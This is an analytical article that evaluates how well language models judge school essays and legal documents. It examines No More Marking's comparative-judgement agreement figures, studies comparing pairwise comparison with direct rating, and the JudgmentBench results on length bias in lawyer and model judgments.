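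All human and machine decisions go into one statistical model. According to the company's *The human in the loop* (2025), the model also places different schools and sessions on the same scale. Scores run from roughly 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of about 40.

### The agreement figures

| Results published | Work judged | Teachers' decisions | Agreement with the model | Agreement between humans |
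|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 5,251 Year 7 pupils, 44 schools | 3,640 | 81% | 87% |
| About June 2025 | 3,851 Year 6 pupils, 73 schools | 3,825 | 82% | "similar" |
| Late October 2025 | About 70,000 pieces from Years 7 to 9, 177 schools | 133,983 | 83% | "similar" |
| November 23, 2025 | History essays by just over 4,000 pupils, 25 schools | not given | 77% | not given |

*AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, published by No More Marking in late October 2025, gives the fullest figures. Teachers disagreed with the model in 22,913 of their 133,983 decisions. In half of these disagreements, the two essays were within 15 points of each other on the final scale, and in 90% they were within 45. Only 324 disagreements, or 0.24% of all the teachers' decisions, involved essays more than 80 points (two standard deviations) apart.

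The company called 83% similar to the usual agreement between humans, without giving a figure for the latter. *The black box of AI assessment* (April 25, 2026), by Daisy Christodoulou, the company's director of education, and Chris Wheadon, its chief executive, put agreement between humans at about 85% and the model's agreement with humans at 82 to 83%. On these figures, the model agrees with a teacher slightly less often than a second teacher would.

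### What the 83% measures

A reader asked what it means for a human and a model to disagree by a number of points when both only pick a winner. No More Marking replied that it looks up the final scores of the two essays and counts an agreement if the teacher picked the one with the higher score. It doesn't compare the teacher's choice with the model's choice on the same pair.

The final scores include the teachers' own decisions, so each decision is checked against scores it helped to set. This hardly matters when only one decision in twenty is a teacher's. But teachers made 133,983 decisions on 70,000 pieces, so they saw each piece 3.8 times on average, almost twice as often as recommended. Some schools probably relied on their teachers much more than others, and in those schools the figure partly measures agreement among teachers.

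It is also unclear whether the company calculated the human figure the same way. If it did, the model is about two points behind. But Christodoulou and Wheadon describe the 85% as how often two people agree on which essay is better, which seems to mean two people judging the same pair. That is a harder test, because either person can make a mistake. Two teachers who each independently pick the better essay 92% of the time agree on only 85% of pairs. If so, a teacher might match a scale built by teachers as much as 92% of the time, which would put the model's 83% up to nine points behind.

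Like reliability, percentage agreement depends on how much the essays differ in quality. When two essays are equally good, a teacher's choice will match the scale only half the time, however good the scale is. The 77% for history could mean that the model is worse at judging history, that the essays were closer in quality, or that history teachers agree less with one another. In its June 2025 post, *Can AI assist the Comparative Judgement of primary writing?*, the company warned that 82% agreement is easier to get than people think.

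The sizes of the disagreements, measured by the gap between the two essays' scores, are more informative. Suppose the October scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 40, and essays were paired at random. If the 22,913 disagreements had been errors equally likely on any pair, half would have had gaps of more than 38 points, and about 3,600 would have had gaps above 80. If teachers had instead chosen as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, less consistently the closer the two scores were, half of the disagreements would have had gaps within about 15 points, 90% within about 43, and about 150 would have had gaps above 80.

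The actual figures were 15, 45 and 324. Most of the disagreements therefore look like ordinary uncertainty about essays of similar quality, which is good evidence that the model doesn't make frequent blunders. But there were about twice as many very large disagreements as the calculation predicts, and these need another explanation.

In *Can you find the AI howler?*, from summer 2025, No More Marking reported that its staff had reviewed every big disagreement between teachers and the model so far and found the teacher at fault each time. Some teachers had clicked the wrong button, and others had marked down good writing because of bad handwriting. This is plausible, but a review by outsiders who didn't know which choice was the model's would be more convincing.

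The company acknowledged in *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) that the model sometimes improves a pupil's writing while transcribing it, which can lead to a wrong judgment. It attributes these errors to the transcription rather than the judging, but they still make the pupil's score wrong.

Reviewing disagreements also can't reveal errors that teachers and the model share. If both overrate long essays, they may both choose the longer but weaker essay in a pair, and that counts as an agreement. Christodoulou and Wheadon recognize this risk, and they report that the models agree with each other more than teachers do.

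A language model can judge essays consistently without agreeing closely with experts, as a study of Arabic essays shows. The study is summarized in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) by RM Compare, a competitor that sells human checks on automated marking. Alzarahni and colleagues had experts and OpenAI's GPT-4o separately compare 90 essays. Scale separation reliability was 0.98 for the model and 0.83 for the experts, but the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.67. With those reliabilities, the correlation could have reached about 0.90 if both had measured the same quality. The model seems to have very consistently judged something that only partly overlapped with what the experts valued.

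### Checks against other tests

Pupils' results on other tests are a better check than agreement with teachers, since a teacher's mistake on one pair can't affect them. In the March 2025 trial, 2,297 pupils had taken a similar test the previous September, and their two scores correlated at 0.65. The company had found a correlation of 0.58 between two earlier tests that only humans judged. Those tests were at different times of year, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the model judges better, but it does suggest that its scores reflect something lasting in how pupils write.

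A larger check followed in autumn 2025, when almost half the schools in a Year 3 assessment chose to use the model and the rest used teachers. No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects* reports an average score of 493 in both groups. About 23,000 of the pupils had taken a Year 2 test that February, judged only by humans, and their scores on the two tests correlated highly in both groups. These correlations are stronger evidence that the model can stand in for teachers on this task than the identical averages, which prove little because schools chose their own group.

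The standard deviation of scores was 39 in the schools that used the model and 46 in the others, so fewer pupils in the first group got very high or very low scores. The company says it isn't sure why.

### Did comparing make the model better?

No More Marking switched to comparison because it was disappointed with the marks that models gave directly. In 2025 it wrote that models asked for marks made "big and inexplicable errors", even when the overall figures looked good. It showed pairs of essays in which a model had given the worse essay the higher mark, but didn't report how often this happened or whether the same model would have chosen the better essay if asked to compare the two.

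The company's figures for direct marking come from 2023. In *More GPT marking data*, it used 156 Year 5 essays on "My ideal job" and checked the scores against stories the same pupils wrote 18 months later. Teachers' comparisons predicted the later scores at 0.73, and marks from OpenAI's GPT-3 at 0.54. Essays with the same GPT-3 mark covered almost the whole range of the teachers' scale. That July, the company reported in *Would you ask GPT-4 to mark your essays?* that GPT-4 had done slightly worse than GPT-3.

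In November 2025 the company cited a correlation of 0.5 for direct marks, from the 2023 experiment, as evidence that models are better at comparing essays than at marking them. But in that experiment a model marked the essays and only teachers compared them, so it can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the judge. The later results come from newer models and different pupils, with a shorter gap between tests.

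The number of judgments changed too. The model now compares a piece of writing with others up to 18 times, while the 2023 posts mention no averaging of repeated marks. In February 2026 the company wrote that the falling price of standard models had helped most, because it could send each piece for judging many times and weed out inconsistent decisions. Benton and Gallacher concluded something similar about examiners, whose comparisons did well because there were many of them. Marking might have improved in the same way if it had also been repeated.

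Newer models can also be good at direct marking. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) had models mark 32,534 GCSE mock exam answers that had each been marked by two examiners. The best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other, and models also did well on English essays. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) found less favorable results for university work in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. Every model marked the weakest assignments too high and the strongest too low, and no model or prompt was best at every institution.

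No More Marking has good evidence that its present system works about as well as teachers' comparisons, but very little evidence that this is because the model compares essays instead of marking them. A controlled test would have one current model both mark and compare the same essays, as other researchers have done. There also seems to be no independent evaluation of the company's service. Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* gives the views of schools that use the service and repeats the company's agreement figures.

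### Double Marker and the missing standard

Schools that run mock GCSEs need marks on the exam board's scale, which comparisons alone can't provide. In August 2026, No More Marking (2026) described a 14-school pilot of Double Marker, a system that combines the model's comparisons with a small amount of ordinary marking.

The model first compares scripts within each school. At this stage, marks on a 40-mark question run from 0 to 40 in every school, so the best script gets 40 however good it is. The model then compares a 20% sample of scripts from each school with the samples from the other schools. These comparisons put all the schools on a common scale, so marks might then run from 4 to 39 in one school and from 0 to 36 in a weaker one.

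However many comparisons the judges make, the best script in the group gets the top mark by definition, even if the mark scheme would give it 30. In the same way, more comparisons couldn't show whether the invented essay C had passed.

Teachers supply the missing standard by marking a sample of answers with the official mark scheme, without seeing the marks from the comparisons. Each teacher marks the equivalent of six or seven scripts. Software then adjusts the comparison marks so that they are no harsher or more generous overall than the teachers' marks, and so that individual marks are close to the teachers'. According to the company's guide, *Double Marker* (2026), a senior marker reviews large discrepancies and can overrule the model.

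Adjusting the marks to fit a sample of teachers' marks brings back the effect of how harshly or generously teachers mark, which comparison had removed. Pooling the sample should even out differences between individual teachers, but if they are all a little generous, the adjusted marks will be too. No More Marking reports that heads of department found the pilot's marks accurate, but it gives no figures for how closely the adjusted marks matched marks the software hadn't used in the adjustment.

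## Essay scores from the same language model by comparison and by direct rating

No More Marking hasn't published a test in which one model both marks and compares the same essays. Shibata and Miyamura (2025), two researchers at the consulting firm Deloitte, ran such a test with five models in *LCES*. All five models' scores agreed better with human marks when the models compared essays than when they gave each essay a mark. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, agreement on one set of essays was 0.633 by comparison and 0.021 by direct rating, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the comparisons used far more calls to the model, and the same models' direct ratings were much better when researchers asked for them differently.

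### From pairs to marks

Shibata and Miyamura used two public collections of essays. ASAP has essays by American school pupils on eight topics, with mark ranges from 0–3 to 0–60. TOEFL11 has essays from the TOEFL, a test for people learning English. Human raters scored the TOEFL11 essays as low, medium or high.

For direct rating, a model read one essay with the topic and a rubric, wrote out its reasoning and gave a score. For comparison, it read two essays with the same topic and rubric, gave a one-sentence reason, and answered "essay 1", "essay 2" or "tie". Shibata and Miyamura asked about each pair twice, with the essays in opposite orders, as No More Marking did in its first school trial. They counted the pair as a tie, worth half a win to each essay, if the two answers contradicted each other or either was a tie.

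They collected 5,000 pairs and used them to train RankNet, a small neural network that produces a score from a numerical summary of an essay's text. Training adjusts the network until the differences between scores predict the wins through the Bradley–Terry formula. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, scores depend only on which essays won, while RankNet also learns which features of the text go with winning.

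Finally, they stretched the scores to fit the mark range, so that the lowest-scoring essay got the bottom mark and the highest-scoring essay got the top one. As in the first stage of Double Marker, the best essay gets full marks regardless of its quality. Shibata and Miyamura acknowledge that the marks will be inaccurate if the group has no very good or very bad essays.

### How quadratic weighted kappa works

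Shibata and Miyamura mainly measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of marks) / (the same average if the marks were paired at random)

Squaring makes one error of two marks count as much as four errors of one mark. Suppose a teacher gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 6. The table shows kappa for four invented sets of marks that a model might give, along with the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the essays.

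| Model's marks | Average squared difference | If paired at random | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 4 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 6.5 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | undefined |

The third set has the essays in the right order, but its scores are two marks too high, which reduces its kappa by more than half. A low kappa can therefore mean that a model can't distinguish good essays from bad ones, or only that it uses the scale differently from the teacher.

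### Results for the five models

The table shows average kappa across the eight topics in each collection. "By criterion" is a more careful form of direct rating that Lee and colleagues published in 2024. The model scores several qualities of the essay separately, and a program combines the scores.

| Model | ASAP: direct | ASAP: by criterion | ASAP: comparison | TOEFL11: direct | TOEFL11: by criterion | TOEFL11: comparison |
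|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.429 | 0.511 | 0.617 | 0.133 | 0.594 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.315 | 0.346 | 0.635 | 0.170 | 0.373 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.670 | 0.021 | 0.356 | 0.633 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.426 | 0.485 | 0.630 | 0.122 | 0.533 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 | 0.491 | 0.653 | 0.238 | 0.532 | 0.645 |

Comparison beat plain direct rating in all ten cases and beat rating by criterion in nine. The exception was Mistral-7B on TOEFL11, where it changed its answer in about half the pairs when the order of the essays was reversed.

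Using a stronger model only partly narrows the gap between the two methods. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five, had the smallest gap on ASAP, 0.144, compared with 0.476 for Llama-3.1-8B. On TOEFL11, its gap was still 0.407, about the same as Mistral-7B's. Comparison scores varied little between models, so the size of the gap mostly reflects how badly each model did at direct rating. All five models are also much weaker than those of 2026.

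### What a score near zero can mean

A model that is too harsh or too generous would have a low kappa but a normal rank correlation. Harshness or generosity can't fully explain Llama's kappa of 0.021, because its rank correlation on the same essays was 0.012.

Ties don't explain the low correlation either, unless Llama gave practically every essay the same score. If a model gave 95% of essays the same score but correctly placed the best 5% above them, its scores would have a rank correlation of about 0.38 with a full ranking of the essays. If it sorted the essays into three equal groups in the right order, the correlation would be 0.94. So if Llama's ties weren't that extreme, its scores had almost nothing to do with quality.

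Coarse scores can be informative. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) had a DeepSeek model rate the fluency of 130 English learners from transcripts and pause statistics. Its single scores were coarse and often tied, yet they had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the average of about 80 human raters. Combining them with a finer measure based on speech timing separated many of the ties and raised the correlation to 0.818.

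Llama's direct ratings failed on the four ASAP topics with longer essays and mostly wider mark ranges, where the rank correlation was between −0.09 and 0.06. On the other four topics, which had the shortest answers and marks from 0 to 3 or 4, it was between 0.42 and 0.62. When Llama compared the longer essays instead of rating them directly, the rank correlation was about 0.7, so it could tell better long essays from worse ones even though its direct ratings did not reflect this.

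Rating by criterion recovered much of this information. The table gives rank correlations for TOEFL11.

| Model | Direct | By criterion | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.148 | 0.669 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.193 | 0.604 | 0.656 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.012 | 0.653 | 0.712 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| GPT-4o | 0.285 | 0.695 | 0.730 |

With Llama-3.1-8B, kappa was 0.277 higher for comparison than for rating by criterion, but rank correlation was only 0.059 higher. Most of the gain in kappa therefore came from where the marks fell on the scale, which rescaling can often fix. On ASAP, comparison also put the essays in a better order. GPT-4o's rank correlation there was 0.732 by comparison and 0.589 by criterion.

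The figures 0.633 and 0.021, which Uehara cites as an example of comparison outperforming direct rating, are better evidence that one way of asking for a mark worked very badly with one small model.

### How much of the gain comes from comparing?

Shibata and Miyamura's comparisons had two advantages over direct rating that were unrelated to seeing essays side by side. One was the likely larger number of model calls. A typical ASAP topic had about 180 test essays, so direct rating took about 180 calls. If each topic had 5,000 pairs, as the design suggests, then at two calls per pair comparison took 10,000 calls, or about 55 times as many.

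The comparisons' other advantage over the direct ratings was that they were used to train RankNet, although the same kind of network could learn from direct ratings too. When Shibata and Miyamura trained it on comparisons among 90% of the essays and applied it to the rest, GPT-4o-mini's kappa was 0.641 on TOEFL11, against 0.658 when the model had compared the test essays themselves. On ASAP the figures were 0.629 and 0.630. RankNet could therefore score essays that the model had not compared almost as well as those that it had.

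Choi, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring zero-shot essay scoring*, used a simpler procedure that helps to separate these effects. Their models compared each essay with 16 others, in both orders, and the essay's score was the share of comparisons it won. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave a kappa of 0.491 on ASAP and 0.574 on TOEFL11. Training RankNet on the same decisions raised these to 0.573 and 0.613. Part of the increase came about because RankNet's scores cluster around the middle, as the human marks do, while shares of wins are spread more evenly.

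Choi and colleagues tested four small models without RankNet on ASAP, TOEFL11 and Ellipse, a collection of essays by English learners, and comparison still gave better overall scores than direct rating in all twelve cases. Some of the leads were small. On TOEFL11, for example, Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.482 by comparison and 0.444 by direct rating. The extra calls may explain the advantage, because each essay had 32 comparison calls and only one rating.

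### Better direct ratings

Choi and colleagues also tried giving Llama-3.1-8B a few essays with their human marks before asking it to rate a new one.

| Essays | Comparison, no examples | Direct, no examples | Direct, 5 examples | Direct, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.491 | 0.252 | 0.560 | 0.661 |
| TOEFL11 | 0.574 | 0.395 | 0.579 | 0.499 |
| Ellipse | 0.526 | 0.141 | 0.477 | 0.403 |

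With five examples, one rating did better than 32 comparisons on ASAP, about as well on TOEFL11 and a little worse on Ellipse. Examples made comparison worse on all three, down to 0.384 on TOEFL11. Choi and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt made it harder for the model to tell which essays to compare.

This resembles Gill's explanation for conflicting results with examiners, that comparison helps most when raters have little guidance. Without marked essays from this exam, a model has to guess what standard a 3 represents. Comparing essays avoids this problem, but so does giving the model five marked essays, which most schools could supply.

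Larger models also gained more from examples. On a smaller sample of ASAP essays, Choi and colleagues found that model size had no consistent effect on how well comparison worked, while direct rating with five examples usually improved as models grew. Direct rating by large models with five examples often did better than comparison without examples.

Neither format did very well compared with a formula that used only an essay's length, vocabulary and grammar. The formula's kappa was 0.558 on ASAP and 0.575 on TOEFL11, at least as high as that of Llama's comparisons.

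A second way to improve ratings is to average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before it outputs one. If the model gives 6 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 8 a probability of 10%, it will usually answer 6, but the weighted average is 6.5. Another essay might also get a 6 but have an average of 5.8. The average can therefore separate essays that would otherwise tie, and it requires only one call to the model.

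Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested comparison and direct rating on three kinds of political text in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*. The models rated how much fear of immigration survey answers expressed, how negative Senate campaign ads were about the candidates, and how far speeches in congressional committees leaned toward grandstanding instead of fact-finding. Models that rated these texts from 1 to 9 used few of the nine scores. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the ads a 1 or an 8. Comparison measured the texts better than these plain scores, but weighted averages did better still.

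The table gives rank correlations with scores built from people's comparisons. Both formats gave the models five examples. The direct ratings are weighted averages.

| Texts | Llama-3.1-8B: comparison | Llama-3.1-8B: direct | Qwen-2.5-72B: comparison | Qwen-2.5-72B: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Campaign ads | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Committee speeches | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

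Direct rating did better even though the test favored comparison in two ways. The human scores came from comparisons, and the models judged each pair in four versions, with the order and labels swapped. Each text appeared in an average of 20 to 38 pairs, depending on the collection.

Comparison often produced smaller errors than direct rating. For the committee speeches, Qwen-2.5-72B's typical error was 0.19 of the scale by comparison and 0.29 by direct rating. As in Hevner's handwriting study, some of this advantage may come from applying the same formula to the human and the model comparisons.

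Even with weighting, direct rating doesn't always match comparison. Choi and colleagues also weighted their direct scores, though only over the two most likely answers, and comparison still did better on essays when the models had no examples. Companies that run closed models reveal few or none of the probabilities needed for weighting, and asking a model to reason before it answers can leave nearly all the probability on one score. Licht and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B put so much probability on its first choice that weighting hardly changed its scores.

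### Learning from comparisons, then rating

Training a model on comparisons might also help it score essays. Hallaç and Oğul (2026), in *Pair2Score*, first trained a small Llama model to tell which of two essays had the higher human mark, and then trained it to predict the marks. They made the pairs from existing marks, much as Benton and Gallacher had. The essays were written by English learners and marked for grammar, vocabulary and syntax.

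Hallaç and Oğul tried eight versions of this training on five splits of the data for each of the three qualities, 15 tests in all. In 11 of them, the best version for that test beat a model trained only on marks. Over all 15 tests, the best version's kappa was higher by an average of 0.012.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the best version differed from test to test. If all nine models were equally good, the best of the other eight would beat the one trained only on marks in about eight tests out of nine, or 13 of 15. Averaged over the five splits, only four of the 24 results for the two-stage versions were better than training on marks alone, and the largest gain was 0.006. Training on comparisons did not reliably make this model a better rater, and the pairs added no human judgments beyond those already in the marks.

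### One mark per essay from newer models

By 2026, a single direct mark from a language model could agree very well with examiners' marks. Fox and colleagues gave each model the question, the mark scheme, the pupil's answer and a one-line instruction, with reasoning set as low as possible. On English essays, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average kappa of 0.75 with the two examiners, compared with 0.65 between the examiners themselves. For the best models, agreement with the examiners was 0.86 in maths and 0.74 in science, compared with 0.84 and 0.69 between the examiners.

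A marker can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other just by making fewer random errors. If the examiners are equally severe and their errors are independent, a marker who made no errors would have a kappa of about 0.79 with each of them. GPT-5.5's agreement with the examiners is not far below that.

The English result is based on 899 essays and only eight questions. The answers came from mock exams run by Medly AI, the company where Fox and colleagues work. The study shows that direct rating can be good enough to replace a second examiner on this kind of exam, but it did not test whether comparison would have done better.

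Studies of university work found much lower agreement. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a 2026 report on psychology exams at three British universities, combined marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The kappa between the combined marks and the human marks was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan. All the models bunched their marks toward the middle, with 47% to 82% of the spread of the human marks. They marked work several points lower when a person had given it 75, and several points higher when a person had given it 50.

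*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found similar bunching when GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 marked 50 first-year bioscience essays against seven criteria. The models' marks were also generally higher than the human ones. According to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026), the two marks for one essay differed by 40 points out of 100.

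Some of this bunching would appear even if the models marked perfectly, because error spreads out the human marks. If half the variance in a university's marks were error, perfectly accurate marks would have only 71% of the spread of the actual marks. The highest human marks also tend to be ones where the error was in the student's favor, so an accurate second marker would usually give lower marks. Kay and colleagues made this effect stronger by choosing essays according to their original marks, to cover the whole range. But error in the human marks is unlikely to explain a spread as low as 47%, or a higher average.

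Inflation and bunching don't change the order of the essays, and a department could correct both by shifting and stretching the marks to match a sample that people have marked. Comparison would need such a sample too, so inflated and bunched marks are not in themselves a reason to switch to it. The order of the essays is a more serious problem, because rescaling cannot improve it. OPRAISE's combined marks had a rank correlation with the human marks of 0.65 at Cambridge but only 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan. Comparison might improve the order, but neither study tried it.

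### With an equal number of calls

Benton and Gallacher's question remains open for language models. Nobody seems to have published a test on essays that uses the same number of model calls for comparison and for direct rating, then averages and rescales the direct ratings.

The nearest equivalent is a test on a different task. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge had to find the best of four answers a model had written to the same request. Rating each answer once took four calls, and comparing every pair took six. The test measured recovery, the share of the possible gain from choosing well that the judge achieved.

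| Judge | Four ratings | Four comparisons | Six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 (pilot) | 79.8% | 73.2% | 68.6% |

Direct rating did better than comparison with both judges, even against six comparisons. But when there were only two answers to choose from, the same paper reported large gains from making the judge pick one, so the result depends on the task as well as the number of calls. Ranking 180 essays is also a different task from finding the best of four answers.

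Evidence from exams is thin. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that on American law exams, a model that used the rubric to compare answers with each other did as well as one that graded them against the rubric. With the political texts and in some of the essay tests, a single well-designed rating matched or beat dozens of comparisons. If the comparison format were enough to give an advantage, the advantage should have appeared in those cases too.

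Comparison may still be a good way to use extra calls, because a model that marks the same essay again usually gives the same mark. When OPRAISE had the models mark 100 essays again over five days, Gemini 3 Flash gave the same mark 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Averaging marks that repeat this often adds almost nothing. Comparing an essay with a different one each time gives the model a new decision to make, and 32 such decisions can separate essays that would all get a 3 out of 5. This reason doesn't apply to examiners. In the Cambridge experiment, averaging 17 marks worked better than turning a similar number into wins and losses, but those marks came from 17 different people.

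## Lawyers and language models judging the same legal work both ways

Most of the studies so far tested either people or models. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same legal documents. Both lawyers and models did better at comparing two documents than at scoring each one against a detailed rubric. But the documents that were supposed to be better were almost always longer. When the researchers made the weaker documents longer instead, the lawyers stopped preferring the better ones.

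### Thirty tasks at three levels

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a test built by Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers. They include charting the harms described in a deposition, redrafting an indemnification clause and writing questions for prospective jurors. Experts at Harvey wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. Its instructions set six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) to the same level, either "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Yang and colleagues generated 50 documents for each task at each level.

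Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level, then either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in all three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next, so nobody judged the same task both ways. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, from about 17 lawyers per task under each method.

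Each lawyer scored all three documents, so comparison couldn't do better here just by canceling differences in how harshly lawyers score. That matters because comparison's advantage sometimes lies only in where scores fall on the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found this with models that reviewed research papers, where comparison's lead disappeared after recalibration.

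### Why the levels were built in

A researcher who tests two ways of judging needs to know the right answer. If experts supply it, they have to use some method of judging too, and the test then favors that method. Licht and colleagues had this problem with political texts, because their human scores came from comparisons. Exam researchers can check against the same pupils' results on another exam, but a legal memo has no second result to check against.

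Court decisions are one possible substitute. In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang considered counting which side's brief a judge cites more. However, a judge may cite one brief more because that side had the better facts. Building the quality levels into the work avoids this problem, much as Bramley and Wheadon's simulations fixed each essay's true quality in advance. The intended order doesn't depend on the rubric or the comparisons, so researchers can check both against it.

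The weakness is that a model told to write an excellent memo may not write a better one. A partner at a large law firm found the differences between levels plausible. GPT-5.4 compared documents from neighboring levels and preferred excellent to good 69% of the time and good to intermediate 67% of the time. But this second check was itself a comparison, so it would have come out the same way if the levels differed in something other than quality that sways a judge who compares, such as length.

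### From a modest edge to a large gap

| Lawyers' results | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, judgments pooled | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgments that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

To assess individual rubric judgments, Yang and colleagues checked whether, when the same lawyer had scored two documents, the one from the higher level had the higher score, counting a tie as half a success. Comparison was 12.7 percentage points more accurate than rubric scoring on this measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6.

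The gap in rank correlation looks much larger, mostly because of pooling. Suppose 17 lawyers compare two levels and each independently puts them in the intended order 66.9% of the time. The majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. The actual pooled results were close to this. Comparison put 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order, and the rubrics put 57% in that order.

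Rank correlation then widens the gap again. With only three levels, swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, and reversing the whole order lowers it to −1. If each pair of levels is ordered correctly with probability *p*, the average correlation is 2*p* − 1. That gives 0.86 for comparison and 0.28 for the rubrics, even though the underlying judgments are only 13 points apart. The reported 0.150 is lower than 0.28, but with 30 tasks a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

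Yang said in the talk that even judges who are right 51% of the time would produce a correlation of 1 if there were enough of them. Getting a single pair right nine times out of ten would take about 4,100 such judges, all independent. Averaging more rubric scores, by contrast, brings the result closer to the order the rubric favors, which may not be the intended one.

The 0.908 also describes levels, not particular documents. With 50 versions of each, two lawyers rarely saw the same one. As a group, the lawyers preferred what Claude wrote on the "excellent" setting. That helps a firm choosing between two AI tools, but it is less useful to someone with one lawyer to rank three memos. When two lawyers compared the same two levels on the same task, they favored the same level just 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

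Judging by their times, the lawyers who compared documents were probably skimming, and length is easy to notice when skimming. The gaps in length between documents suggest that they averaged very roughly 1,500 words. Three comparisons took a little under six minutes, so a lawyer who read all three documents once would have read nearly 800 words a minute. Three rubric scores took about 14 minutes, enough to read the documents at an ordinary speed.

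### The same test with eight models

Yang and colleagues gave eight language models the same work, and all eight matched the intended order more often when judging by comparison. The table shows the share of individual judgments that matched for five of the models.

| Judge | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
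| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |

Claude Opus 4.8 recovered the intended order far better than the lawyers did. It may be an excellent judge of legal writing, but this test can't distinguish a good judge from one that prefers longer documents, because always picking the longer document would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the lawyers' pairs. Claude also wrote the documents, and a related model may be good at recognizing how Claude writes when told to be excellent.

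GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than guessing. Its pooled scores had a rank correlation of −0.250 with the intended order, compared with 0.421 for its comparisons. The way the rubrics work explains much of this.

### What the deductions did

Harvey's rubrics add points for required content and subtract points for faults. According to Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, a fault such as an invented fact loses points because a lawyer has to spend time correcting it. Legal IT Insider's *The Gen AI LLM benchmarking war starts here* lists wrong tone, wrong length and irrelevant material among the other faults that lose points.

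GPT-5.4 gave the excellent documents more points for content, but also took more away:

| Level | Points added | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Yang and colleagues recalculated the results without the deductions. The next table gives the share of the 30 tasks in which GPT-5.4's pooled judgments put two levels in the intended order.

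| Levels | Rubric | Rubric without deductions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate and good | 50% | 73% | 87% |
| Good and excellent | 23% | 57% | 57% |
| Intermediate and excellent | 37% | 83% | 70% |

Without deductions, the rubric does as well as comparison on average (71% for both). So the pooled advantage of comparison for GPT-5.4 depends on these rubrics' deductions, not on whether the model saw one document or two. This was a recalculation after the fact, and counting only points for content favors longer documents, so it doesn't show that rubrics should have no deductions. The deductions may even have been right, since a longer memo has more room for mistakes, and a memo with more mistakes may be worse, whatever setting produced it.

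Removing the deductions changed little for the lawyers. The share of tasks they scored in the intended order rose from 60% to 63% for intermediate and good work, stayed at 53% for good and excellent, and rose from 57% to 63% for intermediate and excellent. Something other than the deductions must explain why their rubric scores often failed to reproduce the intended order.

### Did the rubrics measure what the prompts changed?

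One reason is that the criteria hardly separated the levels. When Yang and colleagues compared the points lawyers gave to documents from different levels on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. An excellent document earned more points than an intermediate one 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

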